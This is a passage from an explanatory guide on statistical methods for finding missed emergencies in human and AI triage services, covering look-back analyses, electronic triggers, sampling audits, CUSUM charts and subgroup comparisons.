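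Follow-up can reveal many diagnostic errors when a symptom is hard to diagnose. In *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness*, 31.4% of 662 dizzy patients had a different diagnosis at follow-up than in the emergency department. Of the 132 patients who turned out to have had a stroke, 18 (13.6%) had first received another diagnosis. The cause was still unclear in 104 patients after follow-up, so a later diagnosis isn't always definitive.

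A triage service should call a random selection of its unflagged patients, since calling only those who sound worrying would find only the misses that a clinician already half suspected. The caller can ask where the patient went for care, what a doctor found, and whether there were symptoms that the system's questions didn't cover. This is one of the few ways to discover, for example, that a woman with back pain could not pass urine when she contacted the service. If a patient doesn't answer, the service should record the outcome as unknown, because the patient may be in hospital or have died. A call the next day can also reveal a miss in time to help the patient, unlike later sources of evidence.

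### SPADE, from a serious diagnosis back to an earlier visit

Follow-up calls are expensive and serious outcomes are rare, so a service can instead search the records that hospitals and insurers already hold on what happened to large numbers of patients. Liberman and Newman-Toker set out one method in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)* (2018). It looks for patients who went home with a harmless diagnosis but soon turned out to have a dangerous disease that could explain the same symptom. Their main example is stroke in patients who had reported dizziness.

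1. Choose a symptom and a dangerous disease that can cause it.
2. Look back from the disease. Among patients in hospital with a stroke, find those whom an emergency department had recently sent home. If unusually many of them had gone home with "benign" dizziness, doctors may be missing strokes in dizzy patients.
3. Look forward from the symptom. Among all patients who went home with benign dizziness, count the strokes over the next weeks and compare the number with the normal rate.
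4. Check the timing. A small stroke often precedes a large one by days, so the returns should cluster soon after the first visit and then tail off.
5. Run controls. Visits for back pain should not be unusually common before a stroke, and heart attacks should not be unusually common after a visit for dizziness.

The number of strokes above the normal rate is an estimate of the harm from missed diagnoses. The controls matter because a search of millions of records will always turn up some patterns by chance.

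Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, applied the look-back step to 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states. In the 30 days before admission, emergency departments had sent 23,809 of these patients (12.7%) home with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke, which the researchers called potential misses. They called 2,243 cases (1.2% of all admissions) probable misses because the diagnosis was a benign headache or dizziness.

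The timing and the controls support the narrower figure. Before a stroke, dizziness was diagnosed 2.4 times as often as expected and headache 1.9 times as often. Both diagnoses clustered in the last few days before the admission, while visits for back or abdominal pain were spread evenly over the month. But visits with other diagnoses also clustered in those last days, so some of the remaining 21,566 potential misses were probably real. With a tenfold range, these figures are a poor estimate of the miss rate, but they are more useful for comparing groups. Probable misses made up 3.98% of stroke admissions among patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.59% among those aged 75 or over, and the odds of a miss were higher for women and for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

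SPADE counts only harm that shows up in the data. It can include deaths if the records cover them, and one analysis in this style linked emergency department discharges to deaths within a week. The stroke study counted only hospital admissions, so it left out patients who died before admission, as well as those who had a stroke after day 30. No version counts missed patients who came to no harm. Liberman and Newman-Toker note that fewer than 20% of people with a minor stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, have a major stroke within 90 days. So for every harmful miss SPADE finds in this group, there are at least four other misses it does not find. Patients also change hospitals. In one study they cite, 37% of patients with a missed brain haemorrhage went to a different hospital the second time, so a hospital that looked only at its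 own records would not have found those misses.

SPADE works best when a missed disease soon gets worse. Cancer usually progresses too slowly for the basic version. Nobody has validated SPADE directly against an independent gold standard. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* also criticises it for estimating errors on average and being hard to interpret for an individual patient. For example, a service might learn that it misses strokes in dizzy patients, but not which patients it missed or why.

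*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* recently extended the look-back approach to ten high-risk conditions, using emergency admissions among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. It estimated a 3.2% rate of potential diagnostic error in the nine days before admission, after allowing for the emergency visits that such patients make anyway. The rate was 5% or less for eight of the conditions but higher for meningitis and spinal abscess. Both are must-not-miss conditions that can begin with ordinary complaints such as a headache or back pain.

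AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, has also released software that runs SPADE in a standard way. The first version dates from December 2025, according to a notice from the hospital association IHA, *New AHRQ SPADE Python Tool for diagnostic excellence*. The software uses insurance claims, so an organisation needs claims or similar records for its patients to use it.

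### Electronic triggers, from a suspicious pattern to a case review

A service can look for individual patients its system may have missed by using an electronic trigger, a rule that searches health records for a pattern that often follows an error, such as an unplanned return to the emergency department within a few days. Clinicians then read the matching records and decide whether somebody missed an opportunity to make the right diagnosis. The trigger's yield is the share of matching records with a real miss.

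Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, wrote two triggers for US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments. The first flagged patients with stroke risk factors who went home after a visit for dizziness and were in hospital with a stroke or TIA within 30 days. Reviewers read 82 of the flagged records and found a missed opportunity in 39 (48%). The second flagged patients who went home with abdominal pain and an abnormal temperature and were in hospital within ten days. Reviewers found a missed opportunity in 31 of 104 of these records (30%).

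Broader triggers can have a very low yield. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* searched the records of five US children's emergency departments for several patterns, including an unscheduled return that led to an admission. The triggers flagged 2,937 records, of which 76 (2.6%) contained a missed opportunity, so reviewers had to read about 39 records for each one they found.

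Software can reduce the number of records that people have to read. Zimolzak and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the reviewers' verdicts. Across their two triggers, it cut the records needing attention from 186 to 67, but it also discarded eight of the 70 real misses. These figures combine the training and test records, so the model would probably do worse on new ones. Marcin and colleagues used a simpler method, measuring how far apart the first and later diagnoses were in the standard classification of diseases. At the most sensitive setting, this reduced 1,204 pairs of diagnoses to 263 for review and kept all 101 discrepancies that the doctors had found. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes a sequence of filters. A language model would extract the diagnoses from the notes, SPADE's symptom-disease pairs would remove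 implausible matches, and further software would narrow the list before a person reads anything.

Every filter in such a sequence can remove real misses, and reviewers usually read only the cases that pass them all. Triggers are therefore subject to a form of verification bias. A trigger's yield is easy to measure, but Marcin and colleagues write that the sensitivity of the common triggers is largely unknown. Patients in the Swiss trial received a risk score that combined a changed diagnosis, a return visit, unexpected care and death. Reviewers found a missed opportunity in 54% of patients with a positive score, but also in 4% of those with a negative one. If negative scores are much more common than positive ones, that 4% can amount to many patients.

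### What must change for AI triage

The studies above measure errors in doctors' diagnoses. An AI triage system may never give a diagnosis, so a service has to start from the disposition, which is the level of care the system recommended. For dizziness, it would look at patients who reported the symptom and whom the system directed to self-care or a routine appointment, as the equivalent of patients sent home with a diagnosis of benign dizziness. The service must store the complaint, the time, the exact advice the patient saw, and enough identifying information to find the same person in hospital records. A general practice can usually do this, but an anonymous chatbot can only ask its users what happened to them.

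The time window should usually be shorter for AI triage than for hospital visits. A stroke 25 days after a hospital visit may still point to a missed warning, but a system that read a single message about a sore throat could hardly have detected sepsis that began three weeks later. A few days is enough for most emergencies, but diseases that develop slowly need a longer window.

Patients also don't always follow the advice. Someone who was told to wait may go to the emergency department that evening because they got worse or never believed the system. If doctors find a serious disease, the advice to wait may still have been a miss, even though the patient came to no harm. If someone ignores advice to go to hospital and arrives two days later in a worse state, that is not a triage miss. A trigger based only on emergency visits after a triage contact would not distinguish either case from patients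 who followed the system's advice.

The look-back step is especially useful for triage because it starts from patients diagnosed with the disease, whether or not the system flagged them. Suppose 50 people reach hospital with sepsis within three days of contacting a service, and the system had flagged 42 of them. Its sensitivity for these patients is 84%, and the service can calculate this without searching the 84,250 unflagged contacts. For a rare condition such as cauda equina syndrome, the same search may find one patient in a year. One patient is too few to estimate sensitivity, but the service can investigate a case it would otherwise not have known about.

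The 84% could still be too high, because the count leaves out patients who died at home, and they are more likely to be ones the system sent home. It could also be too low, because a flagged patient may get antibiotics so early that the hospital never records sepsis, and that success isn't counted.

A bad outcome does not prove that the system made a mistake. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of 21 English general practices, counted a missed opportunity only when there was clear evidence that someone could have acted differently. For AI triage, a reviewer has to read the conversation and decide whether a red flag was present or a reasonable question would have revealed one. Knowing that the patient later had a stroke makes the early signs look more obvious than they were. Reviewers should therefore judge each conversation before learning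 the outcome, and the conversations they review should include some from patients who stayed well.

Published evidence of this kind is scarce, particularly for primary care. Alamoudi and colleagues sorted the 22 studies in an earlier review of AI-supported triage by setting. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals, while the three that covered primary care relied on written cases or interviews. The count covers only that review, and Alamoudi and colleagues mention an Icelandic model for respiratory symptoms that improved risk assessment in community clinics. Noora Health's deployment is also a partial exception, but it has no outcome data yet. General practices' use of online forms has grown much faster than the evidence on what happens to the patients who fill them in.

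### Reading the cases that nobody flagged

A random sample of unflagged cases corrects verification bias directly. If clinicians read a random tenth of the hypothetical service's unflagged cases and find 10 misses, the service can estimate about 100 misses in total and a sensitivity of about 90%. The 10 misses that came to light by accident at the start of this section supported no such estimate, because nobody knew what share of the total they were. (The estimate from the sample is uncertain too, and its precision depends on how many cases the clinicians read.)

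Researchers who test triggers sometimes do the same thing. *Development and validation of trigger tools in primary care* describes a study in which clinicians reviewed records without knowing whether the trigger had flagged them, and the researchers used their verdicts to calculate the trigger's sensitivity. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, triggers flagged 316 of 480 hospital records, and reviewers found harm from antifungal drugs in 138 of them. The reviewers also read the other 164 records and found four more cases, which put the triggers' sensitivity at 97.2% rather than the 100% that the flagged records alone would have suggested.

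Triage misses are much rarer, at about one in 843 unflagged cases in the hypothetical service, which makes reviewers' own errors a serious problem. A random tenth of the unflagged cases is 8,425. If a reviewer wrongly calls 1% of the correct decisions a miss, the sample will produce about 84 false misses alongside the 10 real ones, and the estimated sensitivity will drop from 90% to less than 50%. Disagreement between reviewers is normal. In the Swiss study, two experienced doctors who had practised together on 40 cases reached a kappa of only 0.4 on the next 100. A second clinician should therefore read every case that the first one calls a miss, without knowing the first verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. The second clinician should also read some cases that the first one passed, since otherwise the second reading can only remove misses from the count.

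A service can sample for review a larger share of the unflagged contacts that mention chest pain, a newborn or pregnancy, as long as it records the share for each group and weights the results accordingly. It should still sample every group, because unanticipated misses are most likely to be among the contacts that looked harmless.

If the woman with cauda equina syndrome never mentioned her bladder, a careful reviewer who read her case in the sample would agree with the routine appointment. To find her, the service also has to follow up the sampled patients by calling them and searching hospital and death records a few weeks later. This takes more work per case, but the service only has to do it for the sample.

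## How many cases does it take to detect a problem?

A service that follows up its patients carefully may go months without finding a missed emergency. This is more reassuring the more emergencies the service has confirmed in that time. A system that misses one emergency in ten, on average, still has about a 35% chance of catching all of the next ten.

Only confirmed emergencies count as cases here, since other contacts don't help measure sensitivity. The service must also confirm them in a way that doesn't depend on whether the system flagged them, or verification bias will distort every calculation below.

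### The rule of three

Suppose a system misses a proportion *p* of emergencies. It catches any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* unrelated ones in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a perfect record, the highest miss rate still worth taking seriously is the one at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

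If an AI triage system misses none of *n* confirmed emergencies, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The true rate could still be as high as 10% after 30 emergencies without a miss, or 1% after 300. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from the new keyhole operations. None of the published series they examined included a patient who lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. But they calculated that the true rate could be as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

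In the hypothetical service with 100,000 contacts, 1% of contacts are emergencies, so 3,000 contacts would include about 30 emergencies. For a condition seen once in 100,000 contacts, finding 30 cases would take about 3 million contacts. NHS Pathways, with more than 15 million calls a year, would reach that number in about ten weeks. Noora Health, with 50,000 queries a month, would need five years. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 cases, and therefore 30 million contacts, or about two years of NHS Pathways calls, even if somebody confirms every case.

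The rule also assumes that the cases are unrelated. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses in the supplementary Mount Sinai test came from only four vignettes. The rule would limit its miss rate to 2.3% if the responses were 128 unrelated cases, but the exact limit is 53% if they count as four. Even that calculation assumes that the four textbook emergencies are a random sample.

### Detecting a fall in sensitivity

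A service may know that its system used to catch 90% of emergencies and suspect that an update has made it worse. The number of confirmed emergencies it needs depends on the old sensitivity (*p*₀), the new one (*p*₁) and the risk of error it accepts:

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of announcing a change that hasn't happened, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). For a fall from 90% to 80%, the top line is (0.588 + 0.337)², or 0.855. Dividing by 0.01 gives 86 emergencies.

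Among 86 emergencies, a system with 90% sensitivity misses eight or nine on average, and one with 80% misses about 17. The test declares a fall at 15 or more. Smaller falls are much harder to detect:

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed emergencies needed | Contacts, if 1% are emergencies | Contacts, for a condition seen once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 2,400 | 2.4 million |
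| 80% | 86 | 8,600 | 8.6 million |
| 85% | 316 | 31,600 | 31.6 million |
| 88% | 1,856 | 185,600 | 185.6 million |

The formula is approximate, especially for the smallest sample. The contact figures again assume that the service confirms every emergency. If it confirms only half, it needs twice as many contacts.

The calculation treats the old 90% as exactly known, but it is usually an estimate from an earlier sample, with its own uncertainty. Comparing equal-sized samples from before and after the update takes about 199 emergencies in each.

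Testing whether a system meets a minimum standard requires a separate calculation. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program for Assessing the Depth*, a study of a tool for early stomach cancer, assumed a sensitivity of 85% and required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 75%. It calculated that this would take at least 68 cancers of the relevant type, and planned for 136. With 68, the tool must catch at least 58, which a tool with a true sensitivity of 85% does only slightly more than half the time. A service that runs the same test with 68 cases should expect a good enough system to fail quite often.

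### Auditing the unflagged cases

The hypothetical service has 84,250 unflagged cases, including 100 missed emergencies. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases contains about 1.2 missed emergencies on average and has a 30% chance of containing none.

If reviewers find one miss, the service scales it up to about 84 and estimates a sensitivity of 91%. If they find two, the estimates are 168 misses and 84%. If they find none, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 3 in 1,000, or about 253 misses, which would mean a sensitivity of 78%. The same system is quite likely to produce any of these three results, so a change from one audit to the next is very weak evidence that its performance has changed. Reviewers would have to read about 2,500 random cases to be 95% sure of seeing at least one miss.

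Reviewers can find misses faster by reading suspicious cases first. Suppose the service gives every unflagged case a risk score, and the highest-scoring 5% (about 4,212 cases) contain 80 of the 100 misses. A random sample of 1,000 cases from that group would contain about 19 misses, which is enough to see patterns in how the system fails.

But those 19 don't show how many emergencies the system missed overall. If the service applied their rate of 1.9% to all unflagged cases, it would estimate 1,600 misses and a sensitivity of 36%. If it assumed the other 95% of unflagged cases contained no misses, it would estimate 80 misses and a sensitivity of 92%. The second estimate leaves out 20 misses, all patients whom both the triage system and the risk score rated as low risk.

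The service therefore has to draw some random cases from the rest as well, and give each miss a weight equal to the number of cases that each reviewed case represents. This is a stratified audit. Splitting the 1,000 reviews evenly gives:

| Group | Unflagged cases | True misses | Cases reviewed | Misses found, on average | Weight of each miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by risk score | 4,212 | 80 | 500 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
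| The rest | 80,038 | 20 | 500 | 0.12 | 160 |

On average, the weighted total is 80 plus 20, which gives the correct 100. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes the same method for online platforms, points out that a poor risk score makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because a person judges every sampled case.

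An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single audit. The 500 cases from the low-risk group contain no miss 88% of the time, and the estimate is then around 80. A single miss among them adds 160 to the estimate and makes the system look much worse. The stratified audit is still about as precise as a random sample of more than 2,000 cases, but ruling out a large number of misses in the low-risk group takes many more cases. After 500 cases without a miss, the upper limit from the rule of three is still 480 misses, and lowering it to 100 would take about 2,400 cases without a miss.

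An even split puts too few reviews in the low-risk group for the most precise estimate, even though misses are rare there. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) discusses optimal allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of its results. Here, that would put about 690 of the 1,000 reviews in the low-risk group. The estimate would be only slightly more precise than with an even split, and reviewers would find about six misses instead of nine or ten. A service that also wants to learn from its misses might reasonably keep the even split. When positive cases are very rare, *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) favours importance sampling, in which each case can have its own probability of selection, over stratified sampling.

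In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend estimating the rate of missed problems from a random review of unflagged cases and analysing targeted high-risk samples separately. Separate analysis is the only safe option when clinicians pick out cases that worry them, because nobody knows how likely they were to pick each one. If the service set the sampling rates beforehand, it can combine the groups, but it should still report the counts for each.

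### Watching for a change with a CUSUM chart

A service that tests its sensitivity once a year could take most of a year to notice a bad update. If it tests every week at the usual 5% significance level, it will get two or three false alarms a year. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this problem by updating a running score after every confirmed emergency.

The service first chooses an acceptable sensitivity and an unacceptable one, such as 90% and 80%. Each result then changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 80% than at 90%, a formula that *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives for any yes-or-no outcome:

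- **A miss** is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity (20% against 10%), so the score rises by ln 2, or 0.69.
- **A catch** is slightly less likely (80% against 90%), so the score changes by ln(0.8/0.9), which is −0.12.

A miss raises the score by about as much as six catches lower it. The score never falls below zero, because otherwise a long good period could push it so low that the alarm would be delayed when the system got worse. The score tends to fall to zero at 90% sensitivity and to climb at 80%.

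The service investigates when the score reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 3, the quickest possible alarm takes five misses with no more than three catches between them. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The averages below are for a chart that starts at zero:

| Alarm threshold | Emergencies between false alarms, at 90% sensitivity | Emergencies before the alarm, after a fall to 80% |
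|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 180 | about 32 |
| 3 | about 630 | about 53 |
| 4 | about 1,800 | about 74 |

With a threshold of 3, the chart would detect the fall in the hypothetical service after about 5,300 contacts (53 emergencies) on average and give a false alarm about every 63,000 contacts. The 53 isn't directly comparable with the test's 86 emergencies, because it is an average and some falls take much longer to detect. The chart also produces false alarms for as long as it runs, whereas the test's 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single use. For a condition seen once in 100,000 contacts, 53 cases would take 5.3 million contacts.

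Biased follow-up can stop the chart from working. Suppose the service confirms every emergency it flagged but learns of only one in ten of those it missed. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the service will learn of 800 catches and 20 misses per 1,000 emergencies. The catches will then lower the score much more than the misses increase it, so the chart will almost never raise an alarm.

### CUSUM charts in hospitals

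Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied the method at a maternity unit in Bristol to a rare outcome, a low Apgar score (a rating of a newborn's condition) five minutes after birth. Among women giving birth for the first time, the usual rate was 0.6%, and the researchers designed the chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds. With an alarm threshold of 1, the chart would take an average of 710 births to detect the rise and would give a false alarm every 1,730 births on average. Raising the threshold to 1.5 increased these averages to 1,300 and 4,420.

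The chart for first-time mothers, when run on the 2005 records, gave an alarm at the 755th birth, after seven low scores when four or five would have been usual, and another at the 1,387th. Sibanda and Sibanda conclude that the chart could have given an early warning. They may be right, because the unit as a whole had 27 low scores that year, ten more than expected. But the chart covered 1,966 first-time mothers, and at this threshold about one false alarm was likely among that many births even if nothing had changed.

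A much larger system has monitored deaths in English hospitals since 2007. Researchers at Imperial College London run CUSUM charts on 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every general acute hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). They write to the trust when deaths exceed a threshold. The charts helped trigger the investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries found severe failings in emergency care.

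The designers kept the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per chart per year so that hospitals would take the alerts seriously. Across about 135 trusts with 122 charts each, that still allows up to 17 false alarms a year. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues estimated in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (2018) that chance could account for 49 of the 255 alerts (19%) in nearly three years.

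Nine months after an alert, deaths had fallen by 61% relative to the expected number. Much of the fall came in the first three months, before most of the letters had arrived. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. Another likely reason is regression to the mean, since an alert follows an unusually bad period and the next period is usually closer to normal. A triage service that changes its prompt after an alarm will probably see some improvement even if the change does nothing.

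*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined what the alerts led to. The regulator pursued 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013, and the trusts found care that could be improved in 69% of them and failings that might have affected patients' outcomes in 25%. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much the charts contributed to these findings, because a review of two dozen case notes would probably find something to improve in most hospitals. The system was slow, with a median of 15 weeks between crossing the threshold and sending the letter. It also excludes the rarest conditions, because the researchers withhold alerts when they expect fewer than five deaths.

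A service should set its threshold using its own data. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a CUSUM monitor for gaps between patient groups on 16 simulated diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set did not work reliably on another. The data were entirely synthetic, but a threshold copied from another service would probably be unreliable too.

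Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for reports on automated graders of clinical AI to state which changes the monitoring can detect and how quickly. A triage service could do the same in one sentence, such as "we would detect a fall from 90% to 80% after about 53 confirmed emergencies, or three weeks". However, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

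### Gaps between groups of patients

The averages that hide rare subtypes can also hide gaps between groups of patients. Alamoudi and colleagues give an invented example of how to report sensitivity by ethnicity and deprivation, and recommend adding a measure of uncertainty. The table adds 95% confidence intervals (by the Wilson method) to their numbers:

| Group | Emergencies caught | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
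|---|---|---|---|
| White, least deprived | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| White, most deprived | 150 of 180 | 83% | 77% to 88% |
| Minority ethnicity, least deprived | 70 of 90 | 78% | 68% to 85% |
| Minority ethnicity, most deprived | 55 of 80 | 69% | 58% to 78% |

The overall sensitivity of 83% doesn't show the 21-point gap between the first and last groups. The intervals for those two groups don't overlap, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The seven-point gap between the two White groups is less certain, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 18 if the true sensitivities were equal.

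Alamoudi and colleagues suggest investigating when the largest gap between groups exceeds five points or any group falls below 80%. Groups this small will often trigger the first rule by chance. If the system caught 90% of emergencies in all four groups, the highest and lowest results would still differ by more than five points roughly half the time. Detecting a true difference between 90% in one group and 85% in another with 80% power requires about 686 confirmed emergencies in each. Alamoudi and colleagues warn that analyses of combined characteristics often lack power, and would treat them as exploratory unless they come from large multi-site studies.

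Sensitivity is calculated only from true emergencies, so a comparison between groups is limited by the number of emergencies in the smaller group, regardless of how many patients it contains. A language group that makes up 2% of the hypothetical service's contacts would have about 20 emergencies. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit with no significant gap can mean that there is no gap, that the audit examined the wrong feature, or that the group was too small, and that the result looks the same in each case. A service should therefore publish every "no difference" result with the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

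Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. If a service makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one. The audit by Roy and colleagues covers 15 patient characteristics and 16 diseases, or 240 combinations, and would produce 12 false findings on average at the same level if no real differences existed. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in one group then takes about 155 emergencies, up from 86. Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those the audit reports.

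A strict correction for multiple comparisons is appropriate before claiming publicly that the system is unfair to a group. But it is a bad reason to ignore a possible problem that can be checked quickly. In the example, the most deprived minority group has 25 misses, which a clinician could read in a day or two. If many of them involve the same phrase or the same missing translation, that is better evidence of a problem than a significance test.

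Verification bias can also distort the comparison. If patients in one group are harder to reach by phone or more likely to use a hospital outside the linked records, fewer of their missed cases will be found, and the system will appear to work better for them than it does.

Overall sensitivity can also fall because more patients come from a group for which the system already performed poorly. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) simulated this by gradually adding patients from two groups in which a cancer-detection model did poorly, and its CUSUM chart detected the decline. The chart can't show whether the model or the patients changed, so investigators should check whether the mix of patients has changed before blaming a model update.

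### When a condition is too rare to count

For a condition seen once in 100,000 contacts, no chart or statistical test will help a single service much. The service can instead pool its cases with other services, group similar conditions, or study every case it knows about.

Ten services with 30 cases each can pool 300 cases, enough for the rule of three to put an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate if none was missed. But the services may use different versions of the system, different thresholds or different definitions of a miss. Pooling can also hide poor performance at one service. If nine services have a sensitivity of 95% and the tenth has 45%, the pooled figure is 90%. Services should share individual cases labelled with the service and software version, so that someone can check whether the misses cluster.

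A service that groups patients by shared red flag can still use its own data. Cauda equina syndrome, a spinal abscess and a tumour pressing on the spinal cord can all cause leg weakness or loss of bladder control. Patients with these signs need urgent assessment whichever disease they have, so a service can reasonably measure how often it escalates them. Sibanda and Sibanda note that splitting patients into smaller groups reduces the power to detect small changes and adds false alarms.

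However, the most common condition in a group mostly determines the group's result. For example, stroke and myasthenic crisis can both cause slurred speech. If a slurred-speech group contains 190 strokes and 10 myasthenic crises, a system that catches every stroke but misses every crisis scores 95%. Grouping by red flag also leaves out patients who had no red flag or never mentioned one.

Reviewing every known case individually can reveal a fault that would take years to detect statistically. At Noora Health, the single message about a blood pressure of 167 was enough to expose the gap in the rule for severe hypertension. Because a rule engine is consistent, the system would miss every similar case. With a language model, a miss may be due to chance, so the service can run the same message 50 times to see how often the miss recurs. This doesn't show how often the model would miss the condition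 when patients describe it differently.

The known misses are still a biased sample, and without a count of the cases the system caught, nobody can tell whether misses are becoming more common. Fixing each miss as it arrives can also add rules that raise false alarms among thousands of other patients. Reviewers should therefore read the caught cases too, partly because some will have been flagged by luck, as when the system escalated a patient with a spinal abscess only because of unrelated chest pain.

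A service that has seen three cases of a condition and flagged all of them should report "three of three" rather than "100% sensitivity", because three catches in a row are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%.

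## What can monitoring see before outcomes are known?

Confirming an emergency can take weeks, and a service may wait years for a single case of a rare condition. Without waiting for a diagnosis, the service can monitor what patients write, what the triage system asks and extracts, and which dispositions it recommends. This monitoring can show that something has changed or that a case deserves review, though it can't prove that a disposition was right.

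### How often each rule fires

If someone editing TRACE's vocabulary accidentally deletes the link between "fits" and "seizure", the seizure rule will fire less often from that day. Noora Health can notice the drop without knowing what happened to any patient, but it needs a separate count for each rule because the total number of flags would barely change.

Counts are useful only for rules that fire often. A rule that fires 30 times a month on average will almost never fire fewer than 15 times by chance, so a drop by half is easy to notice. A rule that averages three times a month will not fire at all in about one month in 20, even if nothing is wrong. Counts also can't reveal a red flag that the system has always missed, because the rate was too low from the start and there is no drop to see.

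The rate may change because the patients have changed. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, when patients' characteristics and symptoms changed dramatically. The model was temporarily shut down as a result.

If a system interviews patients, monitoring can also track how often it asks each question. If it used to ask nine in ten back-pain patients about their bladder and now asks six in ten, it will probably miss more patients like the woman with cauda equina syndrome. Few other signals can reveal a symptom the system never asked about, although this one doesn't show which patients had the symptom.

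### Messages unlike the ones in the tests

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs that differ from those the developers used to train or test the system. A common method converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance to the nearest message in the test set. A large distance may mean the patient used untested slang or described a problem missing from the vocabulary.

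The detector can't find a rare disease that begins with ordinary symptoms. A message describing a first attack of porphyria looks like any other message about stomach pain, so the distance will be small. Also, many unusual messages are harmless.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that the idea does not apply straightforwardly to language models, because all clinical datasets are out of distribution for them. A service can avoid part of this problem by comparing new messages with those it has already tested. The paper also recommends pooling signals from tasks that depend on the same capability. For example, two mistranslated messages about seizures and three about bleeding are weak evidence separately, but together they suggest a fault in the translation step.

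A service should also track the mix of languages, ages and complaints, and track each signal separately for each patient group. *TRIAGE* warns that a stable average can hide drift among vulnerable patients.

### Low confidence and disagreement

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and low probabilities can indicate uncertainty. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that raising an alarm when such a signal crosses a single threshold was simple and effective, though its experiments were not clinical. Low confidence may identify patients on the border between two triage levels, but checking for it will miss mistakes made with high confidence. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

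A second model or rule set can also read the same message, and reviewers can check the cases where it recommends more urgent care than the main system does. If the second system only selects cases for review, its false alarms take up reviewers' time but don't send anyone to hospital. Disagreement can reveal a red flag that the main system ignored or ranked too low, but not a mistake that both systems make.

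The rate of disagreement between predictive models can also help detect harmful drift in the data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this, called D3M, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They tested it on a large hospital dataset and report few false alarms from harmless drift.

### A red flag in the explanation but not in the disposition

Software can search each explanation for red flags and compare them with the disposition. If the explanation mentions possible nerve compression but the disposition is a routine appointment, a clinician should read the case. This check targets answers that describe danger but advise waiting, like ChatGPT Health's in the asthma case. It can't find a flag that the system ignored or never asked about, because the explanation won't mention it.

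A simple word search of the AI's explanations would raise many false alarms, because they also list red flags that the patient doesn't have or should watch for. Excluding those mentions can hide real misses. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with ischaemic heart disease who sometimes had chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety, then listed severe chest pain and shortness of breath among the reasons to seek urgent care. Clinicians confirmed this was a triage mistake. A check that skipped conditional advice would have passed the answer, so the software also needs to search the patient's message and medical history.

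### Does drift give an early warning?

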